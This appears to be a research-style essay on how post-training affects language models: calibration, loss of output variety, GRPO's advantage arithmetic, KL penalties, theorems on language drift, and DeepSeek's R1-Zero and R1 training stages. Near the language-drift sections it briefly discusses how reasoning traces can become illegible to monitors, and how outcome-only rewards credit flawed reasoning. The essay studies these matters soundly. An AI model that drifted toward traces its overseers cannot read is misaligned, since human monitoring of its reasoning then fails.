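A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. OpenAI reported that tuning made GPT-4's calibration worse, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the problem as ongoing. Benchmarks are part of the cause. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores also trains for confident guessing.

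*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports more than 650 tests on models from several families. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, even very small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Tuned models were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training.

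Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training penalises. Suppose a base model gives 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its text predictions, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way. Training on preferences or verifiable rewards favours the better answer regardless of whether the model's confidence was justified.

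This gives no reason to expect good calibration from R1-Zero-style training. Step-by-step reasoning harmed calibration on mathematics even in base models, which became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the 50 answers.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that models made with at least 95% confidence. On about 22,000 factual questions, five base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, while their tuned versions each made between 560 and 2,061. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.018 in the base model and 0.262 in the tuned version.

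The chat format explains part of the increase. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. The Llama 3 8B base model made 18 near-certain errors, while the tuned model made 637 with its chat format and 108 without it. The researchers attribute most of the overconfidence to the changed parameters, but by their counts the format accounts for most of the increase in Llama and Qwen and about half in Mistral.

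Neither study tested the confidence that a model states in words, which may be better or worse calibrated than the confidence its probabilities imply. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that blending the parameters of a base model with those of its tuned version, which takes little compute, restores some of the calibration of those probabilities while keeping accuracy high.

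### Why training concentrates probability

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the people who supply the preference labels. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to judge an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

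The effect was clear, but equally correct text can still differ in quality. A clumsy sentence is both improbable and less helpful, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be sound judgment.

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here π_ref is the base model's probability and α the strength of the raters' taste for familiar text. If training reaches the best possible value of the goal given at the start, with its penalty β for drifting from the reference copy, the result is

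π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3, so tuning cubes these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that two users hear the same joke rises from 38% to 64%.

Optimisation can concentrate probability even when raters don't prefer familiar text. If α is zero and raters prefer the third joke by 0.3 points of reward, training multiplies its probability by e³, about 20, before rescaling, and its share rises from 20% to 83%. A larger β would make this increase smaller.

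The formula fits the random-number results well, since tuning amplified the base models' tendency to pick one number most often. It can't explain the losses from supervised fine-tuning, where nobody compares answers. Imitation explains those losses more easily, because a model that learns from examples with little variety will produce output with little variety.

### Getting the variety back

A user can recover some of the variety that tuning removes without further training. Zhang and colleagues asked a tuned model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer at a time. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

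The probabilities may not matter much, though. In *Verbalized Sampling*, human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. The averages were 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method about as good as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse.

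For random draws, *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists several other methods, such as having the model write a random string first or varying the wording of the prompt between attempts. It is often simpler to ask the model for the distribution and have an ordinary program draw from it. Jang and colleagues tested asking for the distribution on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When GPT-4o simulated respondents one at a time, its answers differed from the real distribution by 0.46 on a 0-to-1 scale. When it gave the whole distribution in a single response, the difference was 0.22. Tuned models evidently retain much of the base model's information about the range of possible answers, even if their default answers rarely reflect it.

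### What the tests leave out

Most everyday requests don't require an unpredictable model. Someone who wants an error found in a spreadsheet is better served by the same correct answer every time. The tests also excluded the kinds of failures base models usually have, which a user of a chat product would see. West and Potts discarded the few answers that broke the format, and they kept generating until each model had produced 20 poems of the right length.

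The tuned models do much better where quality counts as well as variety. In the Olmo 3 comparison, a language-model judge preferred the stories of the two fully tuned versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of their comparisons with it, probably because nothing in their training rewarded good stories.

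A single user may not notice the lost variety, since few people ask the same question twice. The loss affects groups, such as a class of students who all ask for an essay idea and get the same few, and anyone who uses a model to simulate a population.

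## Why a reward for correct answers does not protect readability

R1-Zero-style training preserved most of Olmo 3's variety, but it doesn't guarantee readable output. R1-Zero's traces were hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Much of the problem comes from how the training algorithm adjusts the probability of every word in a trace based on whether the final answer is correct.

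### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the company had introduced in 2024. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. For each question, a training step goes as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of responses, 16 in R1-Zero's case.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the response a reward r of 1 or 0.
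3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from r and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. This gives the response's advantage: A = (r − average) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of a response with a positive advantage more probable, and every token of a response with a negative advantage less probable. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update.

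The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from an unfinished response. Guo and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that this network is usually about as large as the model itself, and that the estimate is especially hard to make for long reasoning because the model may later retract what it wrote earlier. GRPO does not need this estimate because it compares finished responses with one another.

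If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a correct response with a garbled trace in two languages gets +1.73 throughout, and a clear explanation made wrong by a slip in its last line gets −0.58. If all 16 responses use the required tags, R1-Zero's format reward adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the average removes it.

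*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if a share p of the responses is correct, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. Nothing else about a response enters the calculation. A correct response counts for more when it is rare. If only 1 of the 16 responses is right, it gets +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so on a hard question the model learns mainly from a single trace, including whatever is odd about it. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

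Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as Lambert notes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later DeepSeek model, describes a later version of GRPO that omits the division. The advantages in the example would then be +0.75 and −0.25, but they would still depend only on the answers.

A reward for correct answers can improve readability indirectly if readable traces reach the right answer more often. Suppose 8 of the 16 traces are clear and 8 are garbled. If two of each kind are correct, the advantages within each kind cancel out (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is about zero), and training favours neither. If three clear traces and one garbled trace are correct, the advantages add up to +2.3 for the clear traces and −2.3 for the garbled ones, so training favours the clear ones. If garbled traces are correct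 more often, training favours garbling.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed selection of this kind in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They studied Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write a long reasoning trace first, and trained them to give correct answers in the direct mode. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and reflective words and phrases, such as "wait", rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. The researchers had not rewarded reflection, but among responses to the same question, the ones GRPO favoured resembled the model's reasoning mode more closely than the others did.

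Human feedback also fails to protect the readability of reasoning traces if the judges see only the final answer, as was the case for R1's helpfulness reward. It can protect readability only if the people or reward models giving the feedback see the traces too.

### The penalty for moving away from a reference model

The training goal given at the start of the report also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Averaged over the model's responses, the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

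D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · ln [ P(t) / Q(t) ], summed over all possible texts t

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if P and Q are the same. Suppose a solution begins with "First" 80% of the time and "Let" 20% of the time under P, and with each word 50% of the time under Q. The divergence is then 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats.

The divergence is large when P often produces texts that Q almost never produces, but not in the reverse case. In the training penalty, P is the model in training and Q is the reference copy, so the penalty is large when the model often writes text that the reference copy would rarely write. A base model rarely writes garbled text, so the penalty should discourage it.

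Mroueh works out the result if training could find the best possible distribution for each question. Relative to the reference copy, the trained model would raise the probability of every correct response by one factor and lower the probability of every wrong response by another. Among correct responses, clear and garbled traces would therefore keep the proportions they had in the reference copy.

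Garbling could still increase, but only if garbled traces led to the right answer more often than clear ones. Suppose the reference copy garbles 10% of its traces, and 70% of the garbled traces and 20% of the clear ones lead to the right answer. Garbled traces then make up 28% of the correct responses, and an ideally trained model that was almost always right would garble about 28% of its traces. If both kinds were right equally often, the share would stay at 10%.

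In real training, the model learns from a few responses at a time, and it uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that helps with one question affects the others. A strange phrase that happens to appear in a few successful responses can become a habit. A fixed reference copy counteracts such habits because it keeps giving the phrase a low probability.

DeepSeek weakened this protection by replacing R1-Zero's reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. After each replacement, the model was no longer penalized for habits it had already acquired, and it could add to them over the next 400 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that a model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference copy balances exploration against stability.

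The penalty was also very small, with β at 0.001. In the version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which averages the penalty over tokens, a divergence of one nat per token would lower the objective by 0.001, while the advantage of a correct response in the example above was 1.73.

Other developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

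A stronger penalty makes traces more predictable, but it can have drawbacks. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on contest mathematics in several ways. They measured legibility by calculating how unlikely each token in the trained model's traces was under the original model.

| Training | Problems solved within 4 attempts | Surprise per token (nats) |
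|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, best checkpoint | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| Plain GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| Penalty with β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| Penalty with β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Responses written jointly with the original model | 54.9% | 0.118 |

With β at 0.001, the penalty made no clear difference to either result. With β at 0.1, it reduced the surprise but also lowered the share of problems solved by about five points. Stopping plain GRPO early reduced the surprise just as much, and the share of problems solved apparently fell less, though each score is uncertain by about two points.

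The best compromise between accuracy and readability came from joint writing, in which either the trained model or its original version was chosen at random to write each word. A response was rewarded only if the two together reached the right answer, which encouraged the trained model to write text that the original could continue. The readability measure is limited because a trace that a small language model can easily predict may still be hard for a person to follow.

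### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove three theorems about how far a model's language can move away from human language. They assume a fixed distribution P_HL that describes how people would reason about and answer each question. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over questions x of D_KL( P_HL(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

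where z is the trace and y the final answer. Nobody can compute P_HL, but the proofs need only that it exists. They also assume that texts have a limited length, and that people and models give every possible text at least some tiny probability.

Sullivan and Koller treat supervised fine-tuning as any series of checkpoints in which each fits the example data at least as well as the one before. They treat reinforcement learning as any series of checkpoints whose average reward never falls, where the reward depends only on the final answer.

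**Theorem 1.** Reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. Over all possible training runs from a given starting model,

sup LD(π_n) = ∞

where "sup" means the least upper bound. The proof blends the starting model with one that always writes the trace people are least likely to write and then gives the right answer. As the share of the second model grows, the reward rises and the probability of anything a person would write shrinks toward zero.

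**Theorem 2.** Supervised fine-tuning has a ceiling. For a given starting model and source of examples, there is a finite number γ such that every possible run satisfies

LD(π_n) ≤ γ

If the model nearly stopped producing some kind of human text, it would fit the example data worse because, under the assumptions, every text has some probability of appearing in that data.

**Theorem 3.** Limiting drift limits reward. For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ > ε such that

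max reward with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than max reward with LD(π) ≤ ε

A reward for the answer alone allows any trace, as the GRPO example suggested and Theorem 1 makes precise. But the theorem shows which runs are possible, not which are likely, and it leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Sullivan and Koller stress that reinforcement learning permits drift without necessarily causing it. *Sparse but Critical* reports that, in practice, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards clearly shifts the model's probabilities at only a small fraction of token positions.

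Theorem 2 offers limited protection because the ceiling, though finite, can be extremely high and depends on the examples. A model that learns from garbled traces will write garbled traces. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a fine-tuned model may drift further than one trained by reinforcement learning on the same task.

The ceiling in Theorem 2 comes from imitating text, whether people or models wrote it, so a model could have this protection without any preference training. The other theorem is not about human feedback either.

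### Whether accuracy requires drift

Theorem 3 has the most serious implications. Sullivan and Koller conclude from it that developers must accept more and more drift to keep advancing the most capable models with this kind of training. If so, developers would always have to give up some capability to keep traces readable.

The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it doesn't depend on how the traces are worded. The divergence is infinite because the best possible model never gives a wrong answer, and so assigns zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes write.

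An example shows how this works. Suppose people get a certain kind of problem wrong 30% of the time. Imagine a model that copies human solutions word for word, but picks a wrong one only once in a million attempts. Its drift is

0.7 · ln(0.7 / 0.999999) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.000001) ≈ 3.5 nats

If the model's error rate falls to one in a billion, its drift rises to 5.6 nats, though every trace is still one that a person would write. A model that writes exactly as people do 1% of the time and produces gibberish the other 99% has a drift of about ln(100), or 4.6 nats. By this measure, the model that mostly writes gibberish is closer to human language than the readable model that is almost never wrong.

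The result depends on the direction of the divergence. Sullivan and Koller put the human distribution first, so a model's drift is high if it rarely writes what people write, including their mistakes. The training penalty uses the other direction, D_KL(π ‖ P_HL), which gives a model that writes only correct human solutions a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. Since this model is always right, allowing more drift could not increase its reward, so Theorem 3 is false in this direction.

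Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift. Their example is a task that people struggle to solve, where most human traces are wrong and lead to wrong answers. A model that is usually right must therefore either write different traces or write the same wrong traces but give right answers. In the second case, the traces no longer mean what they would mean if a person had written them.

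This is a good reply for tasks beyond human ability, and right answers after wrong traces would be a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. But the divergence measures how probable a text is as human writing, not whether a person can understand it. A trace can differ from what people would have written and still be readable. For example, people are very unlikely to write down a new proof before someone finds it, but mathematicians can usually follow it once it exists.

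The theorem also does not establish how much reward a developer would lose by limiting drift. Sullivan and Koller say they have not worked out how steeply the best possible reward rises as the limit loosens, and that very little drift may be enough for some tasks.

The practical evidence suggests that protecting readability often reduces performance only slightly, if at all. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, the joint-writing method reduced surprise, and the drop in accuracy was well within the margin of error. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's traces in one language slightly lowered its performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a case in which training a small model on accuracy alone reduced its language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency fixed this with no loss of accuracy.

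Developers can also reduce language mixing without adding a reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes sampling training responses only from the more probable tokens at each position and applying the same restriction when the algorithm updates the model. A very improbable token, such as a word from another language, is then less likely to appear in a successful response and become more probable as a result. According to the paper, this preserved language consistency well.

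### Tasks that are new to the base model

Reinforcement learning allows drift but doesn't always produce it. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift depends on whether the base model already has a method that solves the task. If it does, training only has to make the model use that method more often. They call this behaviour sharpening, and cite other research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If the base model has no such method, training has to find new behaviour, and new ways of using language can come with it because the reward doesn't depend on the trace.

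The arithmetic of GRPO gives some reason to expect this. When a task is new to the model, correct responses are rare, and GRPO strongly reinforces every token in each one.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is a clear case of sharpening, because most of what the model appeared to learn was reasoning it could already do. When they exaggerated the changes that training had made to the 8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy in the direct mode rose to 72% but never exceeded the 74% the original model achieved in its reasoning mode. Resetting a small part of the trained model's internal activations to their values in the original model removed 75% of the improvement.

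Sullivan and Koller tested their hypothesis on three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a dataset of school math word problems with written solutions. They trained each model by supervised fine-tuning on the solutions and, separately, by reinforcement learning with the DAPO variant of GRPO. They ran each method on each model with five random seeds, for 30 runs.

The untrained models went on to write and answer more questions after the first answer, as base models tend to. The program graded only the last answer, so Sullivan and Koller also counted how often the first answer was right when a model gave more than one, as a sign of ability the model already had.

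| Base model | Untrained, first answer right | Untrained, last answer right | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

No response is counted in both columns for the untrained models, so the columns can be added. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen produced the right answer 61% of the time, and about two thirds of its gain from training came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma produced it only 8% and 3% of the time, so they had more to learn about the task itself.

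To measure legibility, the researchers cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. They gave each fragment, without the question, to three small chat models, which predicted the final answer. A prediction counted as successful if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

Llama's and Gemma's traces were less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen's were about equally legible. The area between the two legibility curves was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and +0.02 for Qwen, where a negative number means the traces were less legible after reinforcement learning. These values hardly changed when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, so the fine-tuned models' higher accuracy doesn't explain the results for Llama and Gemma.

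The researchers also had models from the other random seeds read the traces. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at guessing one another's answers than fine-tuned models were, apparently because each run had developed its own habits. For Qwen, the models trained by reinforcement learning were better at it. A developer therefore can't assume that a second model with the same training will be able to monitor the first.

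The drift was mild, and the examples in the paper are still easy to read. To find two fewer than 25 jewels, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23". In a problem where Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily, Gemma gave Lily 100 friends, added 20, and got the correct total of 120. The program gives this solution the same reward as a sound one.

The results fit the hypothesis but support it only weakly. Qwen was the only model for which the task was familiar, but it also differed from the others in size, pretraining and final accuracy. The comparison has no neutral baseline either. The fine-tuned models had learned from clear written solutions, so part of the gap may come from fine-tuning making traces more legible rather than reinforcement learning making them less legible.

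Sullivan and Koller admit several limits. They had the resources to train only small models, and found only one dataset that suited all three. The drift they observed was much milder than in some traces from the most capable models. They have not tested Theorem 3 experimentally, but plan to.

A model can also become harder to read without learning anything new. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes training multilingual models with GRPO on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. The models' traces tended to return to the main language of their pretraining, even when the question was in another language. This looks more like a return to earlier behavior than something newly learned, but a Ukrainian reader who doesn't know that language still can't follow the trace. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether language mixing counts as drift in their sense, since bilingual people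 also switch between languages.

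## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1, compared stage by stage

DeepSeek built R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It published scores for both and for three intermediate models from R1's training. Comparing the five shows fairly directly what R1-Zero lacked and which later step added it. The scores below come from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2026), and some differ from those in the first version (January 2025).

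### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Besides the mathematics problems, DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 17,000 programming-contest tasks, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The format reward for using the tags counted as much as the reward for a correct answer.

Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt template minimal and did not tell the model to check its work or try a second approach. If the model did either, the habit would have to come from the base model or the training.

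Training ran for 10,400 steps. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Human graders would have cost over $5 million at a dollar per judgment. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours, which cost about $202,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The base model cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

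Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first version of the paper), or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%. Most of the improvement was on hard problems. On MATH, an older set of contest problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%.

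Some of the AIME problems may have appeared in the base model's pretraining text, which runs to July 2024, after that year's contest. Guo and colleagues removed texts that shared ten consecutive words with a test problem, but acknowledge this filter misses paraphrases. CNMO 2024, a Chinese national olympiad for high schools, is a better check because it was held after the pretraining cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so memorised answers can't explain much of its skill.

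The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and a set of ten reflective words, including "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. Part of this late change may have come from DeepSeek doubling the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

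R1-Zero received no worked examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning, but its base model had already been trained on many reasoning traces. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) explains that these came with the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This is close to what Sullivan and Koller call sharpening.

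### What R1-Zero did badly

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. Guo and colleagues report that it was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. Its responses often lacked the formatting that helps a user find the answer.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, is a useful comparison because DeepSeek trained it from the same base model using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that included preference training. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, Codeforces is a rating in programming contests, and Aider-Polyglot tests the editing of existing code. A dash means DeepSeek reported no score.

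| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 | 39.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 75.8 | 59.1 |
| Codeforces rating | – | 1444 | 1134 |
| SimpleQA | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| IFEval | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | – | 24.7 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard | – | 53.6 | 85.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | – | 12.2 | 49.6 |

R1-Zero was much better than V3 at hard problems with a definite answer, but much worse at tests that depend on the form of the response. Its IFEval score was 12 points below the base model's, so training on verifiable rewards apparently made it worse at following instructions. The size of the drop is uncertain because a base model's score depends heavily on the prompt.

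The two programming tests show how a usability problem can look like a lack of ability. R1-Zero beat V3 on Codeforces, where a program only has to pass the tests, but scored a quarter as much as V3 on Aider. Aider requires the model to write its changes to a file in a fixed notation, and a good change in the wrong notation gets no credit. Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the first intermediate model in R1's development followed instructions far better than R1-Zero and still scored only 6.7 on Aider. Lack of practice at this kind of work probably mattered too.

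The required answer format may also have lowered R1-Zero's score on a test of knowledge. R1-Zero scored 88.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 85.6 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of the same questions. R1 scored 2.0 points higher than R1-Zero on MMLU and 7.3 points higher on MMLU-Redux. For MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek had the models put their choice in a named field of a structured data format, which a program then read. Guo and colleagues don't explain why the gap was larger on MMLU-Redux, but the stricter format is a likely cause.

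The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores understate how much R1-Zero had worked out. To avoid favouring long responses, DeepSeek showed the judge only the final summary, meaning the text after the reasoning trace. On reasoning problems, R1-Zero's summary gave only the answer, and a judge will tend to prefer a clear explanation to a bare answer even when both reach the same result. The scores are still a fair measure for a user who reads only the summary.

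### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 to fix these faults while keeping the reasoning. It named the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable worked examples, which produced Dev1.
2. **Reasoning training.** Dev1 went through reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for keeping the trace in one language. The result was Dev2.
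3. **Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples.** DeepSeek used Dev2 to write new reasoning examples, added general ones, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them to make Dev3.
4. **Mixed rewards.** A second round of reinforcement learning, with preference rewards near the end, turned Dev3 into R1.

These four stages cost about $92,000 in computing on top of the cost of R1-Zero, including $10,000 to create the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's figures cover only chip rental, so they leave out the pay of the people who edited and checked the examples.

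### Who wrote the cold-start data

Most of the reasoning in the cold-start data came from R1-Zero. For each of several thousand problems, DeepSeek sampled multiple R1-Zero responses and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Automatic filters removed responses that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

Human annotators and a language model then rewrote the traces in a conversational style. DeepSeek-V3 translated passages in other languages into the language of the question. It also wrote the explained solution that R1-Zero had left out, under instructions to stay faithful to the trace and add no steps. People checked the model's rewrites before DeepSeek used them.

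That last check on the cold-start data is a weak form of human feedback, because people judged a model's outputs and their judgments determined what the next model was trained on. It is hard to tell how much this human work contributed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) notes that the exact composition of the cold-start data is unknown, and Scientific American reports that DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the *Nature* paper.

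Guo and colleagues say they wanted the reasoning trace to read like a person thinking in the first person mainly for product reasons, since users find such traces more engaging. They also concede that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human habits of thought would limit.

### Where the 800,000 examples came from

The second set of examples was much larger. Of its 804,745 examples, about 395,000 were on mathematics, 211,000 on code, 178,000 on general requests and 20,000 on science and logic.

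For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek had Dev2 attempt each problem several times and kept only correct responses. Where a program could not check the answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters select for readability without anyone rating individual responses.

The general examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and role-play, and many came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. For some requests, V3 wrote a reasoning trace before answering. DeepSeek wanted these traces to begin with the user's situation and what the user really needed, and to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone. Human annotators checked the outputs. According to Guo and colleagues, the traces made the model better at interpreting requests, partly because they drew attention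 to constraints on format.

Nearly all the examples consist of a single request and answer. Guo and colleagues warn that this may limit R1 in longer conversations, a weakness LIMA had until its makers added dialogues.

### What the last stage rewarded

The last stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept the verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and the reward for using one language. For general requests, one reward model scored the helpfulness of the final summary and another scored the whole response, including the trace, for harmful content. DeepSeek added the general requests and the preference rewards only for the last 400 steps.

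To produce the helpfulness labels, DeepSeek had V3 compare two answers to the same request four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the four verdicts. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers across the set so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

Under the judging prompt, V3 had to write its own answer first, then look for mistakes in the two answers it was comparing, and then consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise. Human judgment therefore affected the helpfulness reward only indirectly, through the prompt's wording and V3's training. People more directly influenced the two sets of fine-tuning examples, which they edited and checked, than the stage meant to match the model to human preferences.

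### The five checkpoints

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (reasoning training) | Dev3 (800,000 examples) | R1 (mixed rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
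| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

DeepSeek started from the base model three times, for R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev3, so the table does not show the history of one model. Marjanović and colleagues also point out that Dev3 started from the base model. Only two steps, Dev1 to Dev2 and Dev3 to R1, continued training the previous model. R1-Zero influenced Dev1 only through the examples it generated, and Dev2 influenced Dev3 in the same way.

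The fall in AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 59.0% after the cold start is therefore a difference between two models, not a loss of ability in one. Dev1 began as a base model that solved about 16% of the problems, and training on a few thousand examples, many of them edited R1-Zero traces, raised its accuracy to 59%. It got most of R1-Zero's gain by imitation, without any reinforcement learning of its own.

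Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small size of the cold-start dataset. The human style of the traces might also have hurt, but we can't tell from these scores. A fair test would require fine-tuning a second model on the unedited versions of the same R1-Zero traces. The cold start did not harm reasoning across the board, since it helped with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, Dev1 solved 73% of the medium problems and 23% of the hard ones, compared with 59% and 17% for R1-Zero.

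Dev3 is further evidence that a model can write readably and still be strong at mathematics. It matched R1-Zero on AIME after fine-tuning alone, on reasoning traces that DeepSeek had filtered for readability. Dev2 had learned to produce the solutions through reinforcement learning, but Dev3 could learn them by imitation.

### Credit for instruction following

The IFEval score rose by 36.7 points from R1-Zero to R1, and 31.5 of those points came before DeepSeek used any preference reward. The cold start alone accounts for 25.1 points.

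However, R1-Zero is a misleading starting point because its own training lowered its score. Measured from the base model, the cold start added about 13 points. The other 12 points of the gap between R1-Zero and Dev1 are what R1-Zero lost in training.

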